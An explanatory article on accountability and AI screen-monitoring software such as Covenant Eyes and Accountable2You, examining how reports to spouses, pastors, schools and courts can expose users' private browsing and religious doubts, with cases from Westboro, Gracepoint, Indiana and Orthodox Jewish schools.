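# Accountability software and AI monitoring that report private browsing and doubts to parents, clergy and other authorities

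## Why privacy matters to someone who doubts

Accountability software records what a person does on a phone or computer and reports it to someone else. The recipient, called an accountability partner, may be a spouse, friend, parent, pastor or rabbi. The software typically takes screenshots, monitors internet traffic and checks both for certain words and images. Its makers sell it mainly to families and churches, most often as a way to avoid pornography. AI has since widened this reporting. Image and language models now analyze what is on the screen, and some companies that make AI chat assistants tell parents what their teenagers ask about. People also use these devices to ask religious questions, including some they would not ask anyone in their congregation.

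### One woman's way out

Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in Westboro Baptist Church, a congregation of fewer than a hundred people in Topeka, Kansas, that became notorious for picketing funerals with anti-gay signs. Her grandfather founded it, and most members were her relatives. *Unfollow*, a New Yorker profile (Chen, 2015), traces how she came to leave. She ran the church's Twitter presence from the family law firm, where she worked beside her mother, so her public posts were easy to monitor.

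Phelps-Roper was still a believer when she began asking questions. She thought some of the church's prophecies about the end of the world had too little support in scripture, so she opened a second Twitter account under the name Marissa Cohen and followed prominent Jewish users to see whether the predictions were coming true. She also argued with one of them, a Jerusalem web developer named David Abitbol, first in public and then by email and direct message. Abitbol brought up a sign that called for the death of gay people and asked how sinners could repent, as the church wanted, once they were dead. Phelps-Roper raised this with her mother and, for the first time, did not accept the answer. She knew pressing the point would get her into trouble, so she quietly stopped holding that sign and carried others.

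In February 2011 Megan Phelps-Roper began talking to a lawyer she knew only as C.G., and their conversation soon moved to the chat window of an online word game. Her younger sister Grace was used to scrolling through Megan's iPhone, but Megan no longer let her. "What are you hiding?" Grace remembered thinking. Megan first considered leaving in July 2012. She told Grace the next day, and over the following months texted her about whether Hell was real or a story to frighten people into obedience. By the end of October the sisters were secretly moving their belongings to a former teacher's house.

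Almost every step left something for another person to find: the second account, the emails, the game chat, the texts, a journal and finally the boxes. The sisters had also confided in an older couple who wanted to leave. The couple fell out, and the wife gave the sisters away in a letter to their parents. On 11 November 2012 their father read the letter aloud to them, and they left that day.

Monitoring software plays no part in Chen's account. By then, well over a year and a half had passed since Phelps-Roper put down the sign. If a program had been sending screenshots to her father, he could have read the game chat in its first weeks, when she still believed most of what the church taught. No one can know what he would have done, but when a BBC documentary in April 2011 showed how friendly she was with some Dutch filmmakers, he made her block them from her private account, and she took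 this as a warning to step back.

### Blocking and reporting

A content filter blocks material and need not report anything to anyone, while accountability software may let a person see everything and then report what they looked at. Many products do both, which is one reason people confuse the two, but they affect a doubter differently. Someone who meets a blocked page can try a library or a friend's phone, and is no worse off for having tried. Accountability software reports the attempt itself to the accountability partner, which reveals what the person was wondering about. A person who knows this may decide not to search at all, and the software will then have deterred them without flagging anything.

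Religious orders have long had to draw a similar line between restricting communication and reading it. *Information control, isolation, and ideological abuse*, a review on the blog Thing of Things of a book about abuse in Catholic religious life, accepts that a monastery may keep its monks off the internet, or limit them to something like one phone call and four letters home a month. But it says that monks must be free to write whatever they like in those letters, and that their superiors should never read them. The reviewer and the book's author, de Lassus, disagree about restricting books. De Lassus thinks an order may keep out works that could lead a monk to stop being Catholic, while the reviewer thinks no community should restrict books that criticise it.

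Reporting systems also differ a good deal among themselves, in four respects.

| What varies | A narrow arrangement | A broad arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| What the system records | Visits to a few kinds of website | Every screen, or every conversation with an AI assistant |
| What it passes on | An alert, sent only when the system detects something it was set to look for | The full record |
| Who receives it | A friend whom the user chose | A parent, or a religious leader with power over the user's standing |
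| Whether the person can refuse | The user can cancel at any time | Refusal costs the user a role, a home or a place at school |

A topic summary reveals more than an alert but less than a full record. It names the subjects of a person's AI conversations without quoting them, but the words "doubts about Hell" would still reveal most of the conversation to a parent in a strict church. The harm also depends on more than one row of the table. A full record sent to a friend in another city may do less damage than a single alert sent to a minister who can expel the user. An alert can also be a false positive, meaning that the system has flagged something harmless. How often this happens depends heavily on how rare the content it is meant to detect is.

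### Exit, quiet exit and what leaving costs

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the usual terms for two responses to a disappointing firm, organisation or country. Exit means leaving it, and voice means speaking up in the hope of changing it. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Exit and Voice*, Hirschman described a shopper who switches brands as casting a "secret" vote "in the anonymity of a supermarket".

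Exit here means leaving a community or giving up its beliefs and practices. It is rarely as anonymous as changing brands, because a member leaves behind parents, friends and sometimes a spouse. The nearest equivalent is a quiet exit, in which the person leaves privately and in stages, so that others learn of it only when he or she is ready, or never. Many of Phelps-Roper's young relatives had left Westboro this way to avoid confronting their families. She and Grace wanted to explain themselves to their parents, but they also wanted to choose when.

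When Phelps-Roper left her church, she chiefly lost her family, most of whom have not spoken to her since, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Q&A with Megan Phelps-Roper, author of ‘Unfollow’*. Some people lose more. *Grieving the Living*, a study of former Jehovah's Witnesses, includes a woman, whom it calls Sophie, who said that her congregation expelled her for exposing domestic violence. She lost all her friends in the faith, and she lost custody of her ten-year-old son for five years. She stayed close to her own parents, who were Jewish. Her case suggests that how much a person loses depends on how much of their life lies inside the group.

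Some of the harm is emotional. Björkmark, Nynäs and Koskinen (2021), in *Living Between Two Different Worlds*, interviewed 18 people who had left various religious communities in Finland and found that life afterwards could involve fear, guilt, sorrow and a sense of loss. Interviews like these cannot show how common such suffering is, and they leave out people who considered the consequences of leaving and stayed.

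Privacy gives a person time to reduce these harms by finding work, a place to live or friends outside the group. The Phelps-Roper sisters had done a little of this when the letter arrived. Their father drove them to a hotel and paid for the room, but they were too frightened to spend the night there alone. They called the teacher who was storing their boxes and slept on couches in his basement. If the letter had come in August, before they had asked anyone for help, they would have had fewer people to turn to.

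### How a private breach becomes a public one

Sociologists have argued that the harm of a report depends more on what people do with the information than on their learning it. In *Outsiders* (1963), Becker argues that a group produces deviance by making a rule and then treating a particular person as someone who has broken it, so deviance is not a quality of the act itself. He cites a case from the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski's work in the Trobriand Islands. A youth of about sixteen had an affair with his cousin, which clan rules forbade. People knew and disapproved, but nobody acted until a rival accused him in front of the whole community. The youth killed himself the next morning.

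Becker also described the secret deviant, who breaks a rule without anyone noticing or reacting. An Orthodox Jew who eats forbidden food alone in a distant city would be one, and some ultra-Orthodox Jews live double lives, observant in public but not in private. An accountability report can make secret deviance visible, so that others can punish it, even if the person's behaviour has not changed. Becker noted that groups also label people as deviant when they have broken no rule, and a report can lead to this too.

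Amber Scorah, a Jehovah's Witness who worked as a missionary in Shanghai, went through this change without any software. In *Leaving the Witness*, published in The Believer, she describes two elders asking her to meet at a Starbucks because they had "heard about some things that were said". They wanted to know exactly what she had told a young Chinese teacher who had been her Bible student. The meeting led to her removal from the only life she had known for thirty years. When elders expel a member, they also announce it to the congregation, as Scorah explained in an interview carried by LAist. Friends who would have preferred not to know then have to decide whether to keep speaking to the expelled member.

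In *Stigma* (1963), Goffman distinguishes the discredited person, who assumes that others already know about the stigma or can see it at once, from the discreditable person, who assumes that they do not know and so has to manage what they learn. He quotes a professional criminal who used to look over his shoulder before going into a public library, in case anyone he knew saw him, because reading was embarrassing among his associates. A member of a strict church who deletes her search history is in much the same position, and a program that reports her searches takes away her control over what others learn.

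The economist Timur Kuran studied how such concealment affects the group. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he called it preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes him defining this as expressing in public a preference that differs from the one a person would express without social pressure. Kuran applied the idea to the collapse of Communism. Citizens who privately disliked the regime had professed support for it, so they could not tell how many of their neighbours were also pretending. Phelps-Roper did something similar in her last months at Westboro, when she still went to pickets. A journalism student asked whether she ever got tired of them, and she said no. She then wrote in her journal that the problem was that she had stopped believing, not that she was tired.

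Doubters who hide their doubts from the authorities also hide them from one another. The Thing of Things reviewer argues that when every serious conversation in an order has to go through the superior, no member can discover that others share their misgivings. Reports on private messages could have the same effect, because doubters would have reason not to confide in one another. Confiding in other doubters is risky even without software, as the letter to the Phelps-Roper parents showed.

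### The case for being watched

Many people who install accountability software want it. A man who has promised his wife to give up pornography may know that he will be tempted late at night, and he may ask a friend to read the reports so that breaking the promise has consequences. The arrangement would be useless to him if he could hide his browsing from the friend. His faith may well be firm, and he may see the software as a way to live up to it. Parents have a further justification for monitoring, since most people accept that a child's privacy has limits.

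A more ambitious defence is that strictness benefits the members who bear it. It comes mainly from the economist Laurence Iannaccone, who in 1994 set out to explain why strict churches are strong. Fryer (2026), in *The Economics of Religion*, a Wall Street Journal op-ed, restates the reasoning with examples from the church he grew up in, where a man might ask for help with his electricity bill. A church like this works as mutual insurance, and it attracts free-riders, who take the help and give little back. The church cannot see how committed anyone is, but it can demand visible sacrifices of time, money, dress or diet, which half-hearted people will not make. They stay away, those who remain contribute more, and everyone in the group has more to draw on. According to the sociologist's account in *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (Everyday Sociology Blog, 2008), growing churches are the ones that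 tell people to "fish or cut bait", meaning take part properly or leave.

The evidence, none of which concerns surveillance, fits the point but does not prove it. Iannaccone found in several decades of survey data that members of more demanding traditions take part more intensely. Fryer concedes, however, that such traditions may attract people who are already more committed. Fryer also cites a 2025 paper on the Second Vatican Council, after which the Catholic Church relaxed some of its practices. Between 1965 and 2015, attendance fell about 20 percentage points more in Catholic countries than in Protestant ones. The reforms changed doctrine, custom and the language of the Mass together, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from lower demands.

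Iannaccone acknowledged that strict churches "condemn deviants, shun dissenters, and repudiate the outside world". Mohler quotes this passage in *Why Are Conservative Churches Growing?*, where he uses Iannaccone's theory to explain their growth. On this view, shunning helps to keep the group strong by making it so hard to leave. A defender of accountability software could add that churches relied on dress and diet only because they had no better way to see commitment, and that software now offers one.

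That last step is weaker than the rest. Doubters are not necessarily free-riders, because they may contribute a great deal. In March 2011, after she had put down the sign, Phelps-Roper posted more than two thousand tweets, many of them on Westboro's behalf. Screening also works only if half-hearted people stay out or leave. If leaving would mean losing their families, some will stay and pretend, and the group will keep the members its strictness was supposed to screen out. Defenders can reply that no one owes a leaver continued friendship, and political theorists disagree about what a right to leave requires of those who stay. But a church that wants only wholehearted members has some reason of its own to let the others leave without shunning them.

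## Covenant Eyes and the Gracepoint churches

Accountability software began with Covenant Eyes, a company in Owosso, Michigan, that Ron DeHaas co-founded in 2000. DeHaas had two teenage sons and had recently connected his home to the internet. *How helpful is accountability software for those struggling with porn addiction?* (Riggs, 2021) quotes him as saying the filters of the time did not work and could even challenge a teenage boy to get around them. He wanted a report instead. The first version recorded the address of every website the user visited and sent the list to someone the user had chosen. According to Covenant Eyes' *History*, DeHaas took the name from the Book of Job, in which Job makes a covenant with his eyes not to look lustfully at a woman.

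By 2008 the company had nearly 50,000 users. *Accountability Software (Unfiltered Version)*, which DeHaas submitted that year to a task force on internet safety, explains how the software scored each page. It examined the words in the page's address and source code, estimated how mature the content was and highlighted anything unsuitable for an eight-year-old. It did not analyse images. The score came without a reason, so a partner could not tell from it whether someone had visited a pornographic site or a dating site. DeHaas wrote that "there really is nobody who should not be accountable on the Internet." Families made up 89% of the membership, but he also listed schools that required students to use the software on campus, churches that required it on staff computers and parole officers who required it of sex offenders.

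Lists of web addresses became less useful as people moved to social media, where the same app can show family photographs and pornography. In 2019 Covenant Eyes launched Screen Accountability, which takes screenshots and checks them for pornography with an image-recognition model. Roll Call's *Christians turn to artificial intelligence to stop porn use* (2019) reported about 300,000 paying users. Almost all were men, most of them married, and a typical user stayed for about three years. The company now says more than 1.7 million people have used its services since 2000.

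### From screenshot to report

The current product, Victory, has two parts. A program called Victory Shield runs in the background on the user's devices, and the Victory app shows the results to the user and to the accountability partner, whom the company calls an ally.

Victory Shield takes screenshots at random moments, and the user does not notice when it does. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Use of App to Monitor Accused People and Their Families Raises Concerns* (2023) gives a rate of at least one a minute. On computers and Android phones the program captures whatever is on the screen, in any app. On an iPhone, as Covenant Eyes explains, it can take screenshots only in the Safari browser. Elsewhere on the iPhone it checks the names of the websites that the phone contacts and flags those likely to be pornographic. The ally sees only the site's name and not the page, according to Covenant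 Eyes' *What is a Likely-Explicit DNS Connection?*

On Android the screenshots include text messages, with the words blurred. A user can prevent the screenshots by switching to private browsing, but Covenant Eyes' *How does the Victory Shield Android app work* states that the ally then receives a notice about it.

An image model then estimates how likely a screenshot is to contain pornography. Covenant Eyes' *Porn Is a Human Problem, We Provide a Human Solution* lists three possible ratings: explicit, suggestive and clean. Before the screenshot leaves the device, the software shrinks it, adds visual noise and blurs it. Covenant Eyes says it never holds an unblurred image and that no one can reverse the process. A user who tried the product for the True Freedom Trust, a Christian charity in Britain, found that a partner could sharpen a flagged image in stages but never make it completely clear.

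The ally receives all this as a feed in the Victory app. Flagged screenshots are marked for review, and the company has said it also adds a random sample of other screenshots for context, so an ally may see screens that the model rated clean. The blurring makes small print unreadable, but larger text can remain legible. The Equal Justice Initiative describes a screenshot taken during a phone call that still showed the other person's name. If the model detects explicit material, the ally also gets an alert.

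When a user removes the software, the feed records that too, and the ally receives a message about "concerning activity", as Covenant Eyes' *What is a Victory Shield™ Uninstall Activity Event?* explains. Apple does not let Covenant Eyes detect removals from an iPhone, so the company records each installation, and a second one suggests that the user deleted the program in between. On a Windows or Mac computer, the user needs a code to remove the software, and Covenant Eyes says the account's administrator can withdraw permission to obtain it. Sometimes an institution controls the code. Users at Moore College, a theological college in Sydney, must ask the helpdesk if they want to remove the software and cancel, and the college's *How to uninstall Covenant Eyes* warns that they may lose all internet access if their account expires before they do so.

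For a member with religious doubts, the change from words to images was probably an improvement. The old report would have listed the address of an article about leaving the church. The image model would presumably rate the same article clean, and an ally might see it only in the random sample, with the text blurred. The True Freedom Trust reviewer complained that the new version no longer helped with the wider range of websites that the old reports had covered. Covenant Eyes now captures far more of the screen than it did in 2008, but an ally probably learns less about what a person reads. WebChaver, a service for Orthodox Jews, runs on the company's software.

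### Reporting words, or letting an AI watch

Accountable2You, a competitor that also sells to Christian families and churches, still relies on text. Its *Live with Nothing to Hide* advertises monitoring of websites, searches and apps, even during private browsing. The program blocks nothing, and its reports contain no screenshots because the company does not want to tempt the partner with the images the user saw. According to the company's *What Data Does Your App Collect?*, the program may record the words on web pages and in documents, the text of messages, email subject lines and call logs, depending on the device.

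The software searches these records for words associated with objectionable content and rates each item green, yellow or red. According to Accountable2You, a red item can trigger a notification on the partner's phone within five minutes, while yellow items go into an hourly email. The device's owner decides whether a partner may see everything or only the alerts, and can also add trigger words. The company presents this as a way to suit the software to "personal convictions", and a strict family could add "atheism" as well as the name of a dating app.

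A partner with full access can therefore read search terms and article titles, which reveal religious doubt much more plainly than a blurred screenshot does.

Ever Accountable, a third product, uses AI to examine what is on the screen. Its founder, Tyler Patterson, demonstrated it to KSL, a Utah broadcaster. He said that once he had switched it on, there was "an AI watching my screen" that would report anything inappropriate to his wife. Users can set it to flag only hardcore pornography or to include racy pictures. According to the company's description in Apple's app store, the model runs on the phone and works inside popular social apps as well as browsers. Users choose who receives the reports and how much detail they contain. *Which accountability app actually sees what you do on your iPhone?*, a comparison published by the company itself, adds that the app warns the user as soon as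 it detects something and alerts the partner immediately if the user removes it.

Patterson talks only about sexual content. But a model that can interpret the screen in any app could be trained to look for other subjects, so the present limit is more the company's choice than a technical constraint.

### The "#Gay" search

Gracepoint is a Southern Baptist network of churches for students, based in Alameda, California. Grant Hao-Wei Lin, then a member, told his church leader at one of their weekly meetings that he was gay. He expected the church to throw him out, according to All That's Interesting's *Churches Are Using Invasive ‘Shameware’* (2022). Instead, the leader assured him that God still loved him and asked him to install Covenant Eyes, saying it would help him control his urges. Dhruv Mehrotra, an investigative reporter, told Hao-Wei Lin's story in WIRED in September 2022, and other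 outlets then covered it.

These outlets differ on how free Hao-Wei Lin was to refuse. All That's Interesting writes that the leader asked him, while Chamberlain, in *Porn Accountability Platform Covenant Eyes Responds To Accusations of Violating Privacy*, writes that the church required it. The difference may have mattered little in practice, because several former members said they had not felt able to say no, and Gracepoint had provided Lin with a $400-a-month apartment in Berkeley.

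Within a month the leader was sending Hao-Wei Lin accusatory emails. In one, the leader asked, "Anything you need to tell me?" and included a report of everything Hao-Wei Lin had viewed that week. The leader had noticed a search for "#Gay" on Statigr.am, a website for browsing Instagram, which Covenant Eyes had rated "Mature". The software rated his online psychiatry textbook "Highly Mature", its most severe category, which also included pornography, according to OnlySky, a secular news site. The reports also covered his Amazon purchases, the articles he read and the friends whose Instagram accounts he looked at, so the leader could always find something to ask about. Some of the emails were about pages he could hardly remember opening. He later left Gracepoint.

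The ratings resemble the text-based scores that DeHaas described in 2008, which gave a partner no reason for a high number. A leader who sees "Highly Mature" beside a web address has to guess what the user was doing, and Hao-Wei Lin's leader already knew that he was gay and thought of it as a struggle. In Goffman's terms, Hao-Wei Lin was already discredited as a gay man in a conservative church, but without the weekly report he could still have controlled what the leader knew of his everyday interests. A better classifier might have spared him the questions about his textbook, but not necessarily the ones about his shopping and his friends, because the leader had the whole list of web addresses.

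He was one of many at Gracepoint who used the software. Emails between a former church leader and a Covenant Eyes representative indicate that as many as 450 members were enrolled in 2012. Ed Kang, the pastor of Gracepoint's church in Berkeley, confirmed that the staff agreement requires volunteer staff to install Covenant Eyes or Accountable2You. But he said the church discouraged leaders from acting as partners, because the arrangement "seems a bit too heavy". All five former members Mehrotra interviewed had a church leader as their partner.

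Both accounts could be true. In the statement that Chamberlain quotes, Gracepoint called this its "current practice", so its practice may have been different when the five were members. The five are a small group who agreed to speak to a critical reporter, and their accounts cannot show what was usual among several hundred people. Gracepoint added that it expects only volunteer staff to have such an arrangement, and that they choose who sees their activity. That choice is a safeguard if members can turn down a leader who offers to be the partner. It would have been little help to Hao-Wei Lin, whose leader proposed the software in response to a confession.

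Covenant Eyes' spokesman, Dan Armstrong, said that the company shared many of the concerns about what the church had done, that members must consent freely, and that spying on people does harm. He said that when the partner is a church leader or another authority, shame tends to increase, and a person who might have overcome a problem hides it further. The company's position had evidently changed since DeHaas listed churches and parole officers among its customers. Armstrong's remarks are also hard to reconcile with the 2012 emails, in which a company representative corresponded with a church about hundreds of enrolments and so had some reason to ask who would read the reports.

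Eva Galperin, director of cybersecurity at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, went further than the company. She suggested that one could call any app installed in a church setting coercive. This seems too sweeping, because it would include an app that a man asks a friend at church to help him use. A church that supplies a member's housing has power over him that a friend does not. Jacob Lupfer, in a commentary for Religion News Service, complained that Mehrotra showed no curiosity about why believers might want such help. Lupfer thought it honourable that they were willing to let others know them, but he doubted that the apps were the answer. He also pointed to reporting by Christianity Today on former members who had found Gracepoint's supervision of their whole lives harmful, with or without software.

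### An article about atheism

The clearest example of software reporting religious curiosity involves a different app, Accountable2You. A woman identified in the coverage only as Brit was a child when her parents caught her looking at pornography and asked her to install it. Her mother and her pastor were her accountability partners, who received the app's reports. After she looked up atheism on Wikipedia, the pastor sat her down to talk about it. "I was a kid," she told WIRED, but she thought she still had some right to read what she wanted.

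OnlySky presents her experience as part of what happens at Gracepoint, but none of the accounts, including its own, places her in that church. It also assumes that the app alerted the pastor to the article. That is possible, since the software rates items by the words in them, but a partner with full access could have found the article in the ordinary log without an alert. In that case, only a narrower setting or a different partner would have protected her, not a more accurate classifier.

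Nobody has reported what the pastor said to her or whether she doubted her faith at the time. She may have been working on a school essay. Either way, her parents had installed the software to deal with pornography, and it revealed her reading about religion to the person in the church with the most reason to object. She said the app was really about "making you conform to what your pastor wants".

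In its own test, WIRED used a phone to open a page of resources for LGBTQ youth on the US Centers for Disease Control website. The phone it had designated as the partner's immediately received a text and an email about a "Highly Questionable" website. The test probably involved Accountable2You's software, which uses that phrase for its red rating. A teenager who opened such a page could have revealed his sexuality to his parents before deciding whether to tell them.

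### Google removes the apps

Google removed Covenant Eyes and Accountable2You from its Play store on 21 September 2022, the day before WIRED published its article. Mehrotra had asked Google how both apps used Android's accessibility service. The service helps developers support people with disabilities, for instance by reading the screen aloud, and it gives an app access to almost everything the user does. Google told Mehrotra that the two apps had misused it. Its notices to the companies, however, cited the store's general malware policy, and both companies said they never learned exactly what they had done wrong.

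Both companies denied breaking Google's rules. Covenant Eyes pointed out that Google lets apps that are not accessibility tools, including monitoring apps, use its accessibility service if they disclose what they do and obtain consent. It also rejected the label "stalkerware", which Google applied to apps that send a person's data to a third party. It argued that an ally is closer to a second party, because the member has asked him to take on the role. Ben Lawrence, the chief executive of Accountable2You (2022), made similar arguments about consent. He also said the criticism was evidence of a spiritual battle with the devil. He claimed that Google had singled out his company for its stand against sin, citing the other accountability apps that remained in the store. A simpler explanation is that WIRED had asked Google about Covenant Eyes and Accountable2You.

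Lawrence also said that pastors do not see members' activity under his company's group plan for churches, and that the company does not encourage pastors to receive reports from their congregants. Users can remove a partner at any time and can exempt individual apps, such as a banking app, from monitoring. But changing the list of exempt apps alerts every partner, so a user cannot secretly exempt the app she uses to talk to a doubting friend.

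Google approved a new version of Covenant Eyes on 1 March 2023, and Accountable2You was back in Google's app store by 11 March. The Biblical Recorder, a Baptist newspaper, reported that the companies had resolved the privacy concerns, which the companies maintained were mistaken.

A rule based on disclosure and consent protects people from secret installation, but it does not help someone who agrees because a parent or a church expects it. In its own comparison of accountability software with malware, Covenant Eyes described accountability software as "easy to uninstall when the user decides to remove it". That is true for an adult who runs his own account, but not for someone using a computer whose administrator has withdrawn permission to uninstall.

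Jason Thacker, a technology ethicist at the Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, defended the apps with conditions in an article by Baptist Press, the denomination's news service, which the Biblical Recorder carried. He said churches could use the apps if they first found out how they worked, what they collected and who had access to the data. He wanted trusted friendships to accompany the software, and he thought some churches might reasonably do without it. But he accepted that some churches and businesses would require these tools, and asked them to explain exactly what the tools do. With such an explanation, Gracepoint's volunteers would have known what they were agreeing to, but they would not have found it any easier to decline.

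Dawn Hawkins, head of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an anti-pornography group, made a stronger defence in the same article. She said hundreds of people had told her organisation that accountability was the best help they had found, and she compared it to Alcoholics Anonymous. DeHaas chaired her organisation's board at the time. The comparison is also limited, because a sponsor in Alcoholics Anonymous learns what the drinker chooses to tell him, whereas an ally receives a record.

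### A condition of release in Indiana

Courts have used Covenant Eyes too, although its terms of service forbid using it in a "premeditated legal setting". In Monroe County, Indiana, a court granted pretrial release to a man charged with possessing child sexual abuse material, on condition that he use no electronic devices. To check that he complied, the county's pretrial service installed Covenant Eyes on the phones of four relatives who faced no charges: his wife, their two children and an 80-year-old woman whom the wife described as her mother-in-law.

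Probation officers received screenshots of the 14-year-old daughter's YouTube videos and the older woman's underwear shopping. The wife, whom WIRED called Hannah, stopped her online therapy and became afraid to write to the family's lawyer. The children worried that a text to a friend or a video game could send their father back to jail. Hannah's reaction is relevant to doubters too, because she gave up conversations that no rule forbade once she knew officials might see them.

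After less than a week, the court revoked the man's bond solely because Covenant Eyes had reported a visit to Pornhub from Hannah's phone. She said no one had visited the site and a browser tab had refreshed itself in the background. WIRED tested this explanation on an untouched phone, and Covenant Eyes reported a Pornhub visit from that phone too. The company knew of the problem, and its reports carried a disclaimer about background activity. The software also flagged a back brace advertisement that showed a woman in a tank top.

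Kate Weisburd, a law professor, objected that nobody outside the company knows the error rate. At one screenshot a minute, four hours of daily use produces 240 images, so even a model that wrongly flagged only one harmless image in a thousand would produce a false positive about every four days. A wife who trusts her husband can ask him about a flagged image and accept his answer, but a probation officer or a suspicious church leader may not.

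WIRED found that courts in Washington, Montana and Ohio had each ordered at least one defendant to use the software, and that Colorado courts had bought the company's services 60 times since 2017. Indiana brings the total to at least five states.

### Does the software help?

Patterson told KSL that 95% of Ever Accountable's users "immediately see a huge reduction" in their use of pornography. The figure appears to come from a customer survey described in *Accountability vs. porn blocking* (Patterson, 2026). Between 2016 and 2022, the company wrote to people about a month after they started using the app, and 1,474 of them reported how often they watched pornography before and after. Of these, 95% reported watching less, which could mean any step down the survey's frequency scale, and 66% reported having stopped.

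The survey cannot show that the software caused these results. People who had already given up on the app were probably less likely to answer, and those who did answer were reporting their own behaviour. They had also signed up when they were determined to change, so some would have cut down anyway, and the survey had no comparison group of similar people without the software.

Patterson compares Ever Accountable with his other product, a blocker, only 19% of whose users stopped. He discloses that he sells both, that the surveys took place years apart and that 54% of the blocker's users had been watching daily or more, against 28% of Ever Accountable's users. He argues that the comparison still holds because both surveys favour satisfied customers. That would follow only if the two groups were otherwise alike, and by his own figures they were not. Someone who installs Ever Accountable has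 usually also told a wife or friend about the problem, which may account for much of the effect.

Ever Accountable's earlier survey (2016) of 81 people who had been customers for a year reported an average reduction of 89%. This suggests that the benefit can last among those who stay, but the survey has the same weaknesses.

DeHaas has cited a poll by the research firm Barna that included 517 long-time Covenant Eyes users. They scored higher than other people when asked whether anyone helped them avoid pornography, which is to be expected because they were paying for a service that arranges such help. Covenant Eyes also mentions a study in which accountability made people 95% more likely to reach their goals, but does not name it.

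Independent research offers little support for accountability software so far. *mHealth Technologies for Managing Problematic Pornography Use* (Henry, 2022) reviewed the store descriptions of 170 apps, 51 of which offered an accountability partner or a community. None of the descriptions cited research directly showing that the app was effective or safe. No one appears to have published a controlled trial of such software since.

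Such a trial would be feasible. *Hands-off*, a randomised trial of a six-week online self-help course, assigned 264 people to the course or a waiting list. Those who finished the course reported much less pornography use, but 89% of those assigned to it dropped out, leaving about 13 people. A useful trial of accountability software would compare people who had both a partner and the software with people who had only a partner, to test whether the monitoring adds anything to the friendship.

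In *Compulsive Internet Pornography Use and Mental Health*, a survey of American university students, 18% said internet resources such as Covenant Eyes had helped them cut down on pornography. About 80% named their faith, and about the same share named personal motivation. The gap may be partly because few students had tried the software.

Users disagree about how well Covenant Eyes works. Loftus (2023), who had used it for most of a decade, found it really helpful, and disclosed that he earned a commission on new customers. Riggs spoke to a man who called it a great idea but had sometimes viewed pornography anyway, knowing his partner would find out. He recovered only after combining the software with therapy and a support group. Determined users can also evade it. Joshua Duggar, a former reality television star, had Covenant Eyes on his computer but downloaded child sexual abuse material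 undetected by running Linux on a separate part of the disk. DeHaas had told the task force in 2008 that the program did not monitor Linux.

Mark Brouwer, a pastor who works with men trying to give up pornography, made a more basic objection on Covenant Eyes' own blog. He wrote that accountability partners "just don't work" for men who have no other support. When a partner confronts these men, he said, they feel more ashamed, and nine times out of ten they start avoiding or lying to the partner. That figure is an impression from his own work, but his explanation agrees with Armstrong's warning about church leaders. Brouwer would add a partner later, once a man has a recovery programme and friends who accept him. If both men are right, Gracepoint's members had the wrong partners even for giving up pornography.

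## WebChaver and supervised internet use among Orthodox Jews

WebChaver is a nonprofit that supplies Covenant Eyes' software to Orthodox Jews. The user chooses a friend (*chaver* in Hebrew) to receive the reports. WebChaver says the chaver gets a weekly report with any screenshot flagged as explicit, the name of the page and a few other screenshots, all blurred as in Covenant Eyes' own reports. Users can add a filter that blocks explicit sites and switches search engines to their safe settings.

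The religious argument for the service starts from *yichud*, the seclusion of a man with a woman who is forbidden to him. According to WebChaver's explanation, reprinted in Hyehudi's *What Is WebChaver?*, many authorities on Jewish law regard the internet as no different from such seclusion. The remedy is a *shomer*, or guardian, who can check on the person. A chaver, who may be a spouse, parent or friend, does this for someone at a computer. Rabbi Yitzchak Berkovitz supports the service and thinks users should also have a filter.

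The analogy with yichud fits the software because a guardian who might look in at any moment does not have to look in often. But yichud concerns sexual temptation, so although it gives a reason to tell a friend about pornography, it does not obviously justify telling him about an article on who wrote the Torah.

### Conditions of enrolment

Yeshiva Tiferes Yisroel, a boys' school in Flatbush, Brooklyn, told parents to keep the internet out of their homes if they could. Those who could not had to subscribe to WebChaver before the school would enrol their children, JTA reported. The administrators wrote to parents that "as human beings, we cannot trust ourselves". According to The Forward's *Brooklyn Yeshiva Plays Big Brother*, the chaver would receive a detailed log of browsing on the computer, with sites ranked by how likely they were to be objectionable. Covenant Eyes did not yet take screenshots.

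One father told the New York Post that he would not pay $60 a year "so they can monitor me", since his children went to the school and he did not. He may have misunderstood who would monitor him, because parents could choose the chaver themselves and neither article suggests that the school would see the logs. JTA could not establish whether the school wanted to monitor the children, the parents or both, and the school did not return its call.

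Other schools have asked for filters, declarations or inspections instead. Bnos Menachem, a girls' school in Crown Heights, Brooklyn, required filters on every device in a student's home, including her parents' and siblings', as Kestenbaum reported in *Hasidic School That Banned Leggings For Moms Orders Internet Filters, Too*. The school offered to subsidise the cost, according to ChabadInfo's *Bnos Menachem Sends Second Letter*.

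The rules were stricter in Kiryas Joel, a village of about 22,000 people north of New York City founded by Satmar Hasidim, one of the most stringent ultra-Orthodox groups. The Forward's *Hasidic Village Makes Parents Choose* describes a notice that allowed men a smartphone only if their business required it and the phone had an approved filter. Women could not have one. Parents had to list every device in the household on a form and sign a statement that they owned no other phones. The yeshiva would not issue a child's admission card until it had the form.

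Yeshiva Toras Chaim Toras Emes, a school in South Florida, asks families for much less information. Its *Technology Safety* requires each family to meet yearly with an adviser from the Technology Awareness Group (TAG), an organisation that installs filters. The adviser tells the school only whether the meeting took place. Students may not own smartphones, and any device they use must have a filter and stay in a public area of the home. When parents ask why the school makes rules for private homes, it answers that the harm from unfiltered internet can spread from one child to his classmates.

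Some schools send parents to an organisation that inspects their devices for $125, according to a letter and readers' comments in *A Kosher Technology Check?*, published by The Lakewood Scoop, which serves a large Orthodox community in New Jersey. One commenter wrote that the inspectors tell the school whether parents comply. The parent who wrote the letter complained that anyone with something to hide would bring a second phone. Another reader had met with a similar organisation, possibly the same one, and thought that learning what his children could reach on their devices was "worth every penny". The comments are anonymous and nobody names the organisation, so they are better evidence of how parents feel about inspections than of how many schools require them.

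### Tools that block and tools that report

TAG mostly helps people block online content. A coalition of rabbis founded it in Lakewood in 2009, and it now has more than 50 centres and hundreds of volunteers. The volunteers set up filters, usually for free, and remove wifi from cameras and laptops. TAG does not store its clients' browsing data and leaves that to the filter companies. A volunteer fixing a filter may briefly see a list of web addresses the client has visited. In ordinary use, the filter does not send reports to anyone, although a record of the client's browsing may exist.

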